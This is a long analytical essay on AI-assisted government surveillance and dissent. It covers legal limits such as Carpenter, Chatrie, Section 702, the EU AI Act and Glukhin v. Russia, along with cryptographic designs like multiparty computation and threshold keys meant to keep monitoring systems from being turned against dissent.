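The science fiction writer David Brin proposed letting citizens watch the authorities in return. In *The Transparent Society* (1998), he described two cities with cameras on every lamp post. In one, only the police can see the pictures. In the other, anyone can see them, and cameras inside police headquarters let citizens check on the officers. Brin thought that cameras would spread regardless of the law, and that strict privacy rules would mainly help powerful people hide their actions.

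He wanted to preserve some privacy. His second city bans cameras from many indoor places, and he expected that if people could catch others spying on them, they would shame the spies into stopping. He compared this to a restaurant, where diners could stare at the next table but seldom do, partly because the people there would notice.

Mutual transparency can restrain officials. When a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd in 2020, a teenager's video contradicted the department's first account of his death. But equal access to information does not give people equal power, as Schneier objected in 2008. A driver who learns a police officer's name still can't arrest him. Watching the police also doesn't protect someone from her neighbours. In a town that despises gay people, public cameras outside a gay bar would help customers record a police raid, but would also show every employer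 in town who had gone inside.

### Errors that could last indefinitely

Bostrom was concerned about both governments and neighbours. He warned that ubiquitous surveillance could erode anonymity and let "a hegemonic ideology or an intolerant majority view" impose itself on every part of life. But he also thought that people who felt safer might trust one another more and develop social practices that fear of crime now prevents.

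He thought a world government would add a further danger. If a harmful ideology captured it, that could be "game over for political progress", since the regime might never allow an experiment that could reveal a better alternative. Today, a country that suppresses every experiment at home can still learn from others, as Minnesota could learn from the Netherlands, but under a world government with universal surveillance there might be no other country to learn from.

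In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan examined how long such a regime could last. He argued that totalitarian governments had weakened largely because new leaders lost faith in the system, as happened after the deaths of Stalin and Mao, and because freer countries were visibly richer. Surveillance alone solves neither problem, since it doesn't determine what the next leader will believe. Caplan put the chance at 5 per cent that a totalitarian world government would emerge within the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. He lowered the figure to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries did not fall, and raised it to 25 per cent if only one country remained. These are personal guesses, but they show that he feared political unification much more than surveillance technology alone.

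Later writers have argued that AI could also solve the problem of succession. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman concluded that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work that people do, could preserve a detailed record of a ruler's values and run institutions that pursued them for millions of years. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill warned against "value lock-in", the long-term entrenchment of one set of values, even if people now consider those values enlightened. His reason is essentially Mill's premise that people are fallible, since every past society held some values that later generations found appalling.

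No modern totalitarian state has lasted a century, so nobody can test these forecasts against experience. Authoritarian governments also correct some mistakes without help from dissidents. China's leaders ended the one-child policy in 2015 after 35 years, largely because they could see in official statistics that the population was ageing and the workforce had begun to shrink. But if a government forbids a harmless way of life and prevents everyone from trying it, its statistics will contain no evidence that the ban is a mistake.

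## Legal limits and their gaps

A law can stop a government from collecting data, buying it, analysing it, using it to identify people or punishing them for what it shows. Courts and legislatures have made many rules about collection and face recognition but few about analysis, the stage of surveillance that AI has changed most.

### Collecting phone locations

The Fourth Amendment is the main American limit on collection. To search for evidence of a crime, police generally need a warrant from a judge, who must find probable cause to believe the search will turn up evidence. From the 1970s, however, courts mostly did not apply this rule to records a person had shared with a company. Applying that exception to phones and email would leave very little protected.

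The Supreme Court narrowed the exception in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police had obtained a robbery suspect's phone location records from his carrier without a warrant. The justices held, five to four, that obtaining seven days of these records was a search. They reasoned that nobody can take part in modern life without a phone, so phone owners do not really choose to share these records. They left open whether police needed a warrant for records covering a shorter period.

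The Supreme Court answered that question in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). A man had robbed a credit union in Virginia in 2019, and police had no suspect. They obtained a *geofence warrant*, which orders a company to identify phones near a certain place at a certain time. Google supplied anonymised data on every phone within 150 metres during the hour around the robbery, then two hours of movements for a shorter list of phones, and finally three names, including Okello Chatrie's.

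The Court ruled six to three that this was a search, however short the period. Google's records located a phone to within about 20 metres some 720 times a day, compared with 101 for the records in *Carpenter*. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that access to such records gave the government "a virtual panopticon". The government could examine any few hours of anyone's past, including the hours of a political rally.

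The Chatrie ruling does not forbid geofence searches, and the justices left a lower court to decide what a valid warrant for one must show. *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling* (Laperruque and Ringrose, 2026) describes a strict standard and a looser one. The strict standard would require probable cause that everyone inside the geofence took part in the crime, which would rule out most such warrants. The looser standard would require only that everyone there could provide evidence, as a suspect or a witness. Police might then be able to obtain a list of the people at a march because someone broke one window.

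It is also uncertain how far *Chatrie* applies in public places. The Court distinguished an older case, in which police had used a radio beeper to follow a car, partly because the car had stayed on public roads. Laperruque and Ringrose doubt that judges will exempt public places altogether, but no ruling has yet settled whether police need a warrant to follow someone with plate readers or drones, or to identify everyone at a protest by face recognition.

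Judges enforce these rules mainly by excluding evidence from criminal trials, but they often admit evidence obtained in violation of them. The trial judge in Chatrie's case found that the warrant plainly violated the Constitution, but admitted the evidence because the police had acted in good faith. Exclusion also doesn't help people who are never prosecuted, such as a student who receives a warning visit after a march.

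### Collecting foreigners' messages

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let American agencies order communications companies to hand over the messages of foreigners believed to be abroad. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) explains that a special court approved the programme's procedures, for up to a year at a time, rather than each target. There were 349,823 targets in 2025, according to official estimates cited in *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

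Agencies also collect what Americans write to those targets, and the FBI can search for an American's messages without a warrant. Between 2020 and early 2022, FBI staff made more than 278,000 searches that broke the rules. According to the encyclopedia article *FBI Section 702 query violations*, staff looked up Black Lives Matter protesters, people who took part in the January 6 attack on the Capitol, journalists and campaign donors.

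The FBI has since reported far fewer searches for Americans: 119,383 in 2022, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025. Congress wrote the bureau's internal approval procedures into law in 2024. But Goitein (2026) pointed out in testimony to Congress that the FBI had failed to track all its searches, so the real number may be much higher. She added that the 2024 law had greatly widened the range of companies and organisations the government could compel to help.

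Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026. In April, a bipartisan group of legislators had blocked a longer renewal to press for a warrant rule (Guariglia, *Keep Pushing*, 2026). Collection continued after the lapse because existing court approvals remain valid until they expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). The court had reportedly approved another year of collection in March. The Brennan Center for Justice, a legal advocacy group, calculates that collection can continue until 17 March 2027.

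According to a speech in the Congressional Record (2026), the court found major compliance problems on 17 March 2026. If the Brennan Center's date is right, the court renewed the programme the same day.

### Buying what the police cannot demand

In *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*, the police used legal orders to make companies hand over data. Courts have not directly decided whether the same protection applies when an agency buys the data. *Surveillance for Sale*, published in Criminal Legal News, argues that when an agency can buy data, its access depends on its budget rather than on probable cause.

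Tokson (2024) reports in *Government Purchases of Private Data* that most government bodies have concluded they may buy data to bypass the Constitution's restrictions, though a few think the Fourth Amendment applies. Those that allow it argue that a police officer may buy whatever any other customer can buy. Tokson questions whether that reasoning covers constitutionally protected data.

*Chatrie* strengthens the case for protecting location records that the government buys. If people keep their right to privacy when an app records where they go, it is hard to see why they should lose it because the government paid the app's maker. Immigration and Customs Enforcement has argued that its purchased records contain advertising identifiers instead of phone numbers, but analysts can often identify a phone's owner from its location history alone.

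A court may not rule on this for years. Agencies buy data in secret, so the people in the records seldom learn that they have something to challenge. Chatrie knew about the search of his data because prosecutors used it against him, but his case has lasted more than seven years since the warrant.

Buying data also lets agencies get around limits that Congress has set. In 2015, Congress banned the bulk collection of domestic records under foreign intelligence law. Scott argues in *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data* (2026) that the commercial data loophole undermines that ban, because agencies can buy the bulk records they may no longer demand. The FBI's director confirmed in early 2026 that the bureau buys Americans' location data.

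In 2025, Montana became the first state to close the loophole by requiring its own agencies to get a warrant for several kinds of sensitive data, even when they buy the data. The law does not bind federal agencies, so the FBI can still buy the location records of someone in Montana.

### Analysing data the government already holds

Rules about collecting data cannot prevent a government from inferring new information from records it already has. Suppose a city lawfully holds its employees' payroll, plate-reader records, room bookings at public libraries and everything its staff have posted publicly. An official could ask a language model which employees are probably organising a strike, and the model could produce a list from those records.

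There is a serious legal argument that such searches need no further permission. *Section 702*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the government needs no warrant to read information it already lawfully holds, citing, for example, the FBI obtaining a suspected tax cheat's returns from the tax authority. The foreign intelligence court has held four times that searching Section 702 data is not a separate event under the Fourth Amendment.

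The tax example supports this argument less than it seems to. Since 1976, federal law has generally required investigators to get a judge's order before they use tax returns to look for crimes unrelated to tax. Congress can therefore restrict how one part of the government uses data that another part already has.

A federal trial judge in New York rejected the argument in a decision published in 2025, ruling that the government generally needs a warrant to search Section 702 data for an American's messages. The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* identifies this as the first such ruling. The judge still refused to exclude the evidence, again because officials had acted in good faith. The case was on appeal in March 2026.

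A few older rules do apply to analysis. The US Privacy Act of 1974 forbids federal agencies to keep records of how citizens and permanent residents use First Amendment rights such as free speech and assembly. But it exempts records relevant to authorised law enforcement, and an agency that monitors protesters will usually claim that exemption.

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law, regulates AI according to its use. Since February 2025, its Article 5 has banned systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. It also bans systems that use biometric data, such as faces, to infer a person's political opinions, religion, union membership or sexual orientation. National regulators enforce the bans and can fine a company up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each country decides whether its regulators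 can also fine public bodies.

The second ban covers only biometric data. A system may not infer from a woman's face that she is a socialist, but Article 5 does not stop it from inferring this from her messages. Separate EU rules let police process data about political opinions only when strictly necessary, but data protection authorities can't enforce those rules until they find out about the processing.

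The AI Act treats much police profiling as "high-risk", so developers and users must test it, keep logs and arrange human oversight. Those duties were to apply from August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in *The National Law Review*, reports that an amendment has postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 and, for some products, 2 August 2028.

The Act's largest exemption covers AI that a country uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private contractor runs it. A government that labelled climate protesters a security threat could try to avoid every rule in the Act by moving the monitoring to its intelligence service.

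Britain has similar gaps. Privacy International found in November 2026 that the government still exempts the intelligence agencies from many rules when it regulates AI, and concluded that the agencies use AI with few guardrails or consequences. The agencies do need warrants for many kinds of collection, and both a minister and a judicial commissioner must approve the most intrusive kinds. But in 2024 Parliament relaxed the rules for large sets of personal data in which people have little or no expectation of privacy. An agency head can now authorise the use of such a dataset if a commissioner has approved its category. Public posts may well qualify, and language models have made them more revealing.

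### Identifying people in Europe

The AI Act's best-known ban covers police use of "real-time" face recognition and other remote biometric identification in public places. It has three exceptions:

- searching for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people;
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
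- finding a suspect in a listed serious crime that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

A country must pass its own law before its police can use these exceptions. A judge or an independent authority must approve each use beforehand, though in an emergency the police can start first and apply within 24 hours. Article 5 also bans building face databases by indiscriminately copying pictures from the internet or security cameras.

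Police can avoid the ban on real-time searches by filming a march and identifying the marchers after a significant delay. A different article forbids untargeted searches of this delayed kind and usually requires approval within 48 hours for the rest, but the EU has postponed it along with other high-risk duties. In March 2025 Hungary banned Pride marches and let police use face recognition to identify people who attended. Critics argued that this broke Article 5, but whether it did depends partly on how soon after filming the police run the search.

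The Act also requires two trained people to confirm a biometric match separately before anyone acts on it. In the easier rounds of their experiment, the West Point cadets accepted 8 per cent of wrong advice. If two people each accepted false matches at that rate, independently of each other, both would accept fewer than 1 per cent of them. Two officers seeing the same blurred picture and the same similarity score are not independent, so the real improvement would be smaller. Countries can also waive the second check by law for police and border authorities if they consider it disproportionate. The two-person requirement, too, is postponed to December 2027.

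### Identifying people in the United States and Britain

Congress has passed no general law on police face recognition, so American limits come mainly from states and cities. San Francisco banned its own agencies from using the technology in 2019, and other cities followed. *The Washington Post* reported in 2024 that San Francisco police had asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them. A city ban also cannot stop a federal agent from scanning a face in the street.

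A 2020 Washington State law allows agencies to use face recognition, but not on people because of their political views or because they attended a lawful event. It also generally requires a warrant for continuous surveillance. Restricting the purpose of a search addresses the harm to dissent more directly than banning one kind of camera, but it is harder to enforce because someone has to prove why an officer ran the search.

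States have tried several approaches to plate readers:

- New Hampshire requires police to delete most plate records within three minutes.
- Virginia set a limit of 21 days in 2025 and restricted the sharing of records with other states.
- Illinois forbids sharing for immigration enforcement, but in August 2025 its secretary of state announced that Flock Safety had given the federal border agency access to Illinois data anyway.

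British police began using live face recognition without a statute written for it, relying on their general powers and on data protection and human rights law. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used the technology unlawfully, partly because officers had too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to place the cameras. The court did not ban it, and police responded with more detailed policies. In December 2025 the Home Office opened a consultation on a dedicated legal framework.

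### Acting on the result

*Glukhin v. Russia* (2023) is the leading European judgment on using face recognition against a protester. The European Court of Human Rights ruled unanimously that Russia had violated Nikolay Glukhin's rights to private life and free expression when it traced, arrested and fined him over his protest with a cardboard figure. The judges found that using such intrusive technology against him was not "necessary in a democratic society", because he had endangered nobody and had committed only a minor offence. They added that its use could have a chilling effect on other protesters.

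The Court left room for police to use face recognition to look for someone who had committed a serious crime at a demonstration, but it required detailed rules and strong safeguards against abuse, especially for live searches. Its reasoning applies to the 46 countries that remain in the European human rights system, including their intelligence services, which the AI Act exempts.

The AI Act forbids decisions that harm a person's legal position if they are based solely on a real-time biometric match. An officer who glances at the match before making an arrest might satisfy this wording, but people are not good at noticing when such a match is wrong.

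In the United States, the First Amendment generally forbids the government to punish people for lawful speech, regardless of the technology used to find them. That protection is unsettled for non-citizens, as the conflicting decisions on deporting pro-Palestinian protesters show. They also have less protection from illegal searches, because the Supreme Court held in 1984 that immigration judges can generally consider evidence that a criminal court would exclude.

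### Bills in Congress

Congress debated Section 702 for much of 2026, while reformers also tried to close the commercial data loophole. Their most comprehensive bill is the *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026*, which Senators Ron Wyden, Mike Lee, Elizabeth Warren and Cynthia Lummis introduced in March. According to the office of Rep. Lofgren, one of the House sponsors, it would renew Section 702 for four years, require a warrant to read Americans' messages and ban the federal government from buying Americans' data.

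| Bill | What it would do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Government Surveillance Reform Act (S. 4082) | Warrant rule with emergency exceptions, ban on buying data, four-year renewal | Referred to the Senate Judiciary Committee in March; not law |
| S. 3893 | Warrant rule, fewer companies obliged to help | In the same committee as of September; not law |
| Protect Liberty and End Warrantless Surveillance Act | Warrant rule, limits on buying data | Not law |
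| H.R. 8035 | Renewal of Section 702 without changes | Not law |
| Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act | Ban on buying data that would otherwise need a court order | House passed a version in 2024, but the Senate did not; not law |
| Annual defence bill | Could carry a renewal of Section 702 | Negotiators had not decided by 18 November |

The defence bill matters most in the short term because Congress passes one every year. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, reports that supporters of Section 702 want to use the bill to renew the programme before a new Democratic majority takes over, because that majority would probably reform it. More than 25 civil society groups wrote to Congress on 12 November to oppose the plan.

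None of these bills would do much about AI that reads public posts. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Stop the Chill* (2026) proposes that Congress bar federally funded police forces from using AI for sentiment analysis of whole populations' online speech. The group points out that both the left and the right have been targets. In 2021, four years before the reported AI review of foreign students' accounts, the US Postal Service used AI tools to monitor right-wing accounts discussing protests against lockdowns.

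The proposal restricts analysis directly, but its wording would be easy to evade. Police could ask a model who plans to attend a march, or map who replies to whom, without doing sentiment analysis. They could also monitor everyone who follows a particular union and deny that this is a whole population. A rule against compiling lists of people by their lawful political activity would cover more of these cases, though the police would want exceptions for threats of violence.

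### The security case

Officials argue that these limits would cost lives. In November 2026 the heads of American intelligence and the attorney general warned Congress that delay in restoring Section 702 endangered people at home and troops abroad. The government says more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on the programme. Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* also says the programme has saved lives.

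This evidence supports collecting foreigners' messages, which the Government Surveillance Reform Act would still allow. It shows much less about whether the FBI should need a warrant to search those messages for information about Americans. House Intelligence Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Himes One Page Fact Sheet on FISA Section 702* makes the more relevant argument that Congress made more than 50 changes in 2024 to protect Americans and improve the FBI's poor record. The fall in reported searches suggests that the FBI can manage with far fewer, though it does not show how many useful leads the FBI lost.

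Investigators would probably lose some leads under a warrant rule. Suppose an analyst finds an unknown American phone number in a terrorist's messages and wants to see who else has been in touch with it. The number alone may not amount to probable cause, in which case a judge would have to refuse the warrant. Emergency exceptions help when an attack is imminent, but not with a weak early clue. Reformers have to accept this loss, which is reasonable given how often the FBI ran searches on protesters and donors without a good reason.

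The same trade-off exists for location data. Police learned almost nothing from witnesses and security cameras about who robbed the Virginia credit union, but they identified a suspect from Google's records. They had obtained a warrant first, so a warrant requirement did not prevent that search. Waiting for a warrant can slow an investigation, so most proposals allow exceptions for emergencies.

Agencies can also argue that a ban on buying data would deny them what advertisers and foreign spies can still buy. This is a good reason to restrict sales to all buyers, but a weaker reason to let the police have the data, because advertisers cannot arrest or deport the people in their records.

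Monitoring everyone's opinions has the weakest security justification because it works much better for identifying dissenters than for finding rare attackers. Police would lose little by giving it up and could still investigate reported threats.

### What law can do when courts are weak

A government may be able to misuse surveillance without openly defying a court. In 2015 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, sued the NSA over its surveillance. An appeals court dismissed the lawsuit because defending against it would have exposed state secrets, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023, so it ended without a ruling on whether the surveillance was lawful.

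Officials can also seek another source of authority. Six days before Section 702 lapsed, two senior Republican senators asked the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, to have the intelligence agencies draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap. Many of the programme's safeguards depend on the attorney general and the director of national intelligence, who write its procedures and certify them to the court. In June 2026 President Trump made Bill Pulte, a housing regulator, acting director. A critic argued in Techdirt that appointing someone so political and unqualified showed why Congress had to reform the programme.

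Other governments ignore judgments. Russia left the European human rights system in 2022 and passed a law under which it does not carry out the European Court's later rulings, so Glukhin's victory did not restrain the Moscow police.

A legislature can also remove a protection after people have relied on it. American law required census answers to be kept confidential, but Congress lifted that requirement in 1942. The historian Margo Anderson and the statistician William Seltzer found in 2007 that the Census Bureau had then given the Secret Service the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area.

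Laws that work before any abuse begins are more useful against such a government than laws that depend on a later lawsuit. Section 702's expiry date, for example, meant that its opponents only had to block a renewal, whereas repealing a permanent law would have required majorities in both houses and probably the president's signature. The lapse has not yet ended the collection, but once the last approval expires, agencies will generally need a separate court order for each target unless Congress acts or the president finds another way.

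Deletion rules do not depend on a judge's courage either, as long as the police follow them while the government still obeys the law. A later government could repeal New Hampshire's three-minute limit and start keeping every plate record from that day, but it could not use plate records to find out who had driven to last year's protests, because those records would already have been deleted.

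## Designs meant to keep a monitoring system from being turned on dissent

Some researchers want to build limits into monitoring systems instead of relying on law alone, so that a system could find someone making a bomb but would be hard to use against someone organising a march. Dissidents would be safer if nobody built the system, so these designs matter mainly if there is a good reason to build one.

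### The case for surveillance on standby

The best-known reason comes from Bostrom, whose argument has six steps:

1. Some future discovery may let one person, or a small group, kill on an enormous scale with materials that are available everywhere.
2. A few people would do this even at the cost of their own lives. Bostrom finds it plausible that they number more than one in a million.
3. Punishment does not deter such people, and secrecy fails because other scientists will make the same discovery.
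4. A government therefore has to stop them while they are still preparing.
5. It might have only hours or days of warning, but a reliable monitoring system takes years to build.
6. It would therefore have to build the system beforehand, though it could leave most of the capacity unused until the danger appeared.

If one person in a million could destroy a city, that would be about 8,200 people worldwide, and a system with 99 per cent recall would miss 82 of them. The argument therefore requires almost perfect recall, which operators usually approach by accepting more false flags. A system that nobody has run at full strength is also unlikely to be that reliable on its first day.

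Bostrom considers it an open question whether such a discovery is possible, and the strength of his argument depends on how likely it is. He also suggests partial measures, such as monitoring certain biology laboratories more closely and limiting DNA synthesis to a few supervised companies. These would cover only some of the dangers, but they would threaten dissent far less, because screening DNA orders, for example, doesn't give a company access to people's political conversations.

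### Replies to Bostrom

In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen takes catastrophic risks seriously but is extremely hesitant about surveillance as a remedy, and suspects there are other solutions. He still thinks it is worth asking whether anyone could design "provably beneficial surveillance", which would suppress those risks while leaving people at least as free as they are now. By "provably" he means very strong guarantees, backed by mathematics where it applies and by practical safeguards elsewhere.

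Nielsen notes that most existing surveillance systems have had little outside oversight, have rarely divided the work among organisations with different motives, and have often faced no effective competition. He finds this encouraging because it leaves obvious improvements to try. But these improvements may be missing because the governments running the systems did not want them.

The writer Maxwell Tabarrok rejects universal surveillance even if the danger it is meant to prevent is real. He argues that cheap vaccines, better protective equipment or stronger immune systems could also defeat an engineered virus, and that faster technological progress would make these defenses more likely to arrive in time. His critics replied that an attacker has to release a virus only once, while a vaccine, even after it is invented, has to reach almost everyone before the virus does.

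Tabarrok's second argument is that a government can prevent attacks for centuries only if it stays in power that long, so it would have a reason to hunt its opponents as well as bomb-makers. He adds that governments have committed most of history's largest killings, and that being able to prevent a catastrophe does not give rulers a motive to do so. Bostrom accepts that a standby system could make oppression more likely, but suggests that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a crisis. That helps only if the safeguards survive the crisis, because otherwise a frightened government would have a finished surveillance system without them.

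### Turnkey totalitarianism

Bostrom quotes a 2013 warning from Julian Sanchez, a researcher at the Cato Institute. Sanchez imagined a law that put cameras in every home but let officials switch them on only with a warrant. He argued that even if officials obeyed this law scrupulously for years, the cameras would be hard to remove and too powerful a tool if the wrong people ever gained control of them.

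*Turnkey totalitarianism* refers to the danger that a later government could turn a monitoring capacity built for limited use to total control. In a 2012 interview that the EFF quoted, former NSA official William Binney held his thumb and forefinger close together and said that America was "that far from a turnkey totalitarian state".

Intruders can also activate surveillance tools meant for a government. In the early 2000s, Vodafone's Greek network used exchanges whose software could tap calls for the police, although the company had not bought the system for managing those taps. Intruders secretly activated the tapping function and listened to about 100 phones in 2004 and 2005, including the prime minister's.

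Other writers think good law can manage the risk. In Cato Unbound's *Legal Safeguards, Not Disarmament* (2014), the legal commentator Benjamin Wittes argued for restricting the NSA's powers by law instead of giving up its capabilities. He thought a democracy could reasonably strike many different balances between the risk that the agency is watching ordinary people and the risk that it is failing to watch dangerous ones.

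Cato Unbound's *Rules and Architectures* (2014) shows why the technical arrangement matters as well as the law. Vodafone had revealed that six countries demanded direct access to its network so they could tap calls without involving the company. When a phone company must connect each tap, its staff would notice if the number rose from hundreds to millions, but with direct access, nobody outside the government would.

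### Learning one fact and nothing else

Bostrom's proposed safeguard is *structured transparency*, designing an information system so that each party learns only what an agreed purpose requires. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bomb-sniffing dog, which can indicate that a bag is safe without revealing the books and medicines inside.

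Most monitoring reveals much more than its purpose requires. A video that shows whether a suspect was in a shop also shows everyone else who was there, and once the police have a copy, the shop can't control how they use it. An inspector appointed to watch the police would see the video too. Trask and colleagues call these the bundling, copy and recursive oversight problems, and argue that cryptography can reduce all three.

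One method searches several sets of records and reveals only the matches. Suppose someone has robbed banks in three towns, and the phone masts near each bank recorded 50,000 phones on the day of the robbery. Police would normally collect all three lists. *Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance* (Segal, Feigenbaum and Ford, 2016) presented a practical way to avoid this. In a search of this kind, several independent bodies each scramble every number with their own secret key, using a method that gives the same result in any order. A phone recorded in all three towns therefore has the same scrambled code on each list. The bodies jointly unscramble only those codes, so the police might learn two numbers instead of 150,000.

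*Secure multiparty computation* extends the idea to other calculations. Suppose a man buys 3 kilograms of a chemical in one shop and 4 in another, and the authorities want to know only his total. Each shop splits its figure into three random-looking shares that add up to the right answer once everyone ignores all but the last two digits:

| | Body A | Body B | Body C | Sum | Last two digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
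| First shop's shares | 20 | 45 | 38 | 103 | 03 |
| Second shop's shares | 71 | 60 | 73 | 204 | 04 |
| Each body's total | 91 | 105 | 111 | 307 | 07 |

No body can work out either purchase from its own shares, but each can add its shares together, and the bodies can combine these totals to get 7 kilograms. A longer calculation could reveal only whether he had exceeded a legal limit. The purchases stay secret only if at least one body refuses to pool its shares with the others.

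The bodies could in principle run any program this way, including a language model, but the extra computing may make it too expensive. If it multiplied costs by 1,000, reading one person's words for a year would cost about $1,000 instead of $1, far above Bostrom's estimate of $140 for the entire system. A government short of money would then have a strong reason to choose the version without the protection.

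*Redaction* software hides faces or names, and the operator restores them only when a warrant arrives. But this protects people only as long as the operator follows that rule, because the original data must be kept somewhere. Privacy SOS's *Almost an Orwellian surveillance state?* reports Binney's claim that before the attacks of 11 September 2001 the NSA had developed a way to collect the world's communications while anonymising Americans' data. He has said that the agency dropped the protection after the attacks and used the technique on Americans.

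### Three keys out of five

A government could make the names harder to restore by dividing control among several bodies, such as a court, a parliamentary committee and a privacy regulator. Cryptography can enforce the division. It takes three points to determine a parabola, because infinitely many pass through any two. The secret key can be the height at which a parabola crosses the vertical axis, with each of five bodies holding a different point elsewhere on the curve. Any three bodies can then calculate the key, but fewer than three learn nothing about it.

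Suppose each body has a 20 per cent chance of capture, meaning that people who want to misuse the system gain control of it. If the five chances are independent, the chance that at least three fall is:

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ = 5.8 per cent

With a single body, the risk would be 20 per cent instead of 5.8 per cent. The improvement is large, but the safeguards on a system that is hard to dismantle have to hold for a long time. If the risk is 5.8 per cent per decade, and each decade is independent, the risk over 50 years is about 26 per cent.

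The five bodies' risks of capture are also unlikely to be independent. One party can win an election and appoint all five heads, or a terrorist attack can frighten all of them at once. The next table shows the results if each body's total risk stays at 20 per cent but part of it comes from a single event that captures all five.

| Chance of one event that captures all five | Chance of misuse |
|---|---|
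| 0% | 5.8% |
| 5% | 7.9% |
| 10% | 11.0% |
| 15% | 15.2% |
| 20% | 20.0% |

Adding more bodies cannot reduce the risk below the figure in the first column. Requiring all five to agree doesn't protect against a shared takeover either, and it makes the system less useful in an emergency. If each body is unavailable 10 per cent of the time, at least three of the five can respond 99 per cent of the time, but all five can respond only 59 per cent of the time.

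In January 2025 President Trump removed three of the four sitting members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which Congress had set up to review surveillance programmes. That left the board without a quorum. Several oversight bodies would be less likely to be disabled at the same time if they were in different countries or if opposing parties chose their members. But governments would hesitate to give foreigners a veto over their police, and a determined government could change how it appoints members of the domestic bodies.

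Some cryptographers have proposed making searches deliberately laborious. In one proposal, each phone secretly picks a random set of other people's phones to hold the means of unlocking it. The police would need official approval to identify those phones, and would then have to physically find enough of them. This would restore some of the protection people had when surveillance was expensive. The delay might be tolerable in a single murder inquiry, but it would be far too long for a system that had to stop an attack within hours.

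### Proof that secret orders followed the rules

Secret surveillance is hard to check because publishing an order would warn the suspect. Princeton CITP's *Secure protocols for accountable warrant execution* describes a solution that divides the work between a company that holds the records, an investigator who wants them and a court that authorises access. Edward Felten, a computer scientist whom Trump later removed from the oversight board, developed it with Josh Kroll and colleagues at Stanford.

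Frankle, Park and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, designed a system for the whole US federal judiciary. It combines three techniques:

- **Commitments.** A judge who signs an order publishes a code calculated from it. The code works like a sealed envelope, since nobody can read the order from it, but the judge cannot later substitute a different order.
- **Zero-knowledge proofs.** A company can prove that the data it handed over matched a valid order, without revealing the data or the order.
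- **Joint statistics.** Courts use multiparty computation to publish totals, such as the number of orders of each kind, without pooling their secret files.

In tests, the techniques were efficient enough for the federal courts' caseload. In 2018 the researchers were exploring a prototype with individual judges, according to MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, where several of them worked.

The public record of commitments has to be *tamper-evident*. Each new entry can include a code calculated from the entry before it. Changing an old entry would then change every later code, and anyone who had saved a recent code would notice. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* (Goldwasser and Park, 2017) proposed records that nobody could backdate and that the public could audit even if the rules were secret.

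A proof of compliance shows only that officials followed a rule. If the rule allows the police to investigate "extremists", the proof can show that each order used the right form, but not that its target was dangerous. A permanent log will also preserve whatever reason officials enter, even a false one. The total number of orders can mislead too, because one order may cover millions of people. To reveal a shift to mass surveillance, the courts would also have to publish the number of people affected.

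### Machines that forget

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, has argued that AI could eventually make monitoring less intrusive. A Stasi officer who opened a letter to look for an escape plan also learned about the writer's illness and love affairs. Software could search for the plan and discard everything else, much as a bomb-sniffing dog signals the presence of explosives without revealing what else is in a bag. Garfinkel points out that American airports first showed security staff detailed images of passengers' bodies, until software replaced the images with a cartoonish figure. Axon, which makes police body cameras, uses AI to blur the faces of bystanders.

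If software can do all the monitoring, no person needs to read the data. With multiparty computation, the institution might not even need to hold the data in readable form. Garfinkel expected AI to reduce people's privacy from institutions in the near term, and his longer-term optimism depends on encrypted computing becoming practical.

This design would help against abuses like those of the NSA employees who looked up their former partners, but it would help dissidents much less. If the government is looking for critics, the software will report their criticism even if it discards unrelated details of their private lives. Garfinkel's argument mainly concerns institutions that collect data because they need it to provide a service, which he distinguishes from those that abuse their power.

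It might not reduce the chilling effect much either. A user can't check for herself what a distant computer has deleted, the way she can see that an airport screen shows only a cartoon. Cryptographers could check the proofs for her, but she would have to trust them and believe that no second system was keeping a copy.

### When the government changes the target list

The method that finds a phone near three robbed banks would work equally well for finding phones at three demonstrations. It would give the police a list of the most committed protesters while concealing everyone else's movements. The tools enforce whatever flow of information the designer chooses, and Trask and colleagues acknowledge this general problem, calling the tools "morally agnostic".

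The list of targets therefore needs protection too. A government could publish the instruction that determines what the model flags, along with a code identifying the model's exact version, and require approval from three of the five bodies to change either. This would stop an official from quietly replacing "violence against ministers" with "contempt for ministers". But developers release new models every few months, and each may flag different material under the same instruction. The five bodies would have to approve frequent updates that few of their members understood, and might come to approve them without scrutiny.

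A monitoring system is much easier to protect from misuse if it detects only narrow physical targets. Independent laboratories can test whether a sensor responds to an explosive and ignores everything else, but they cannot test in the same way whether a model recognises "extremism", because officials decide what the word means.

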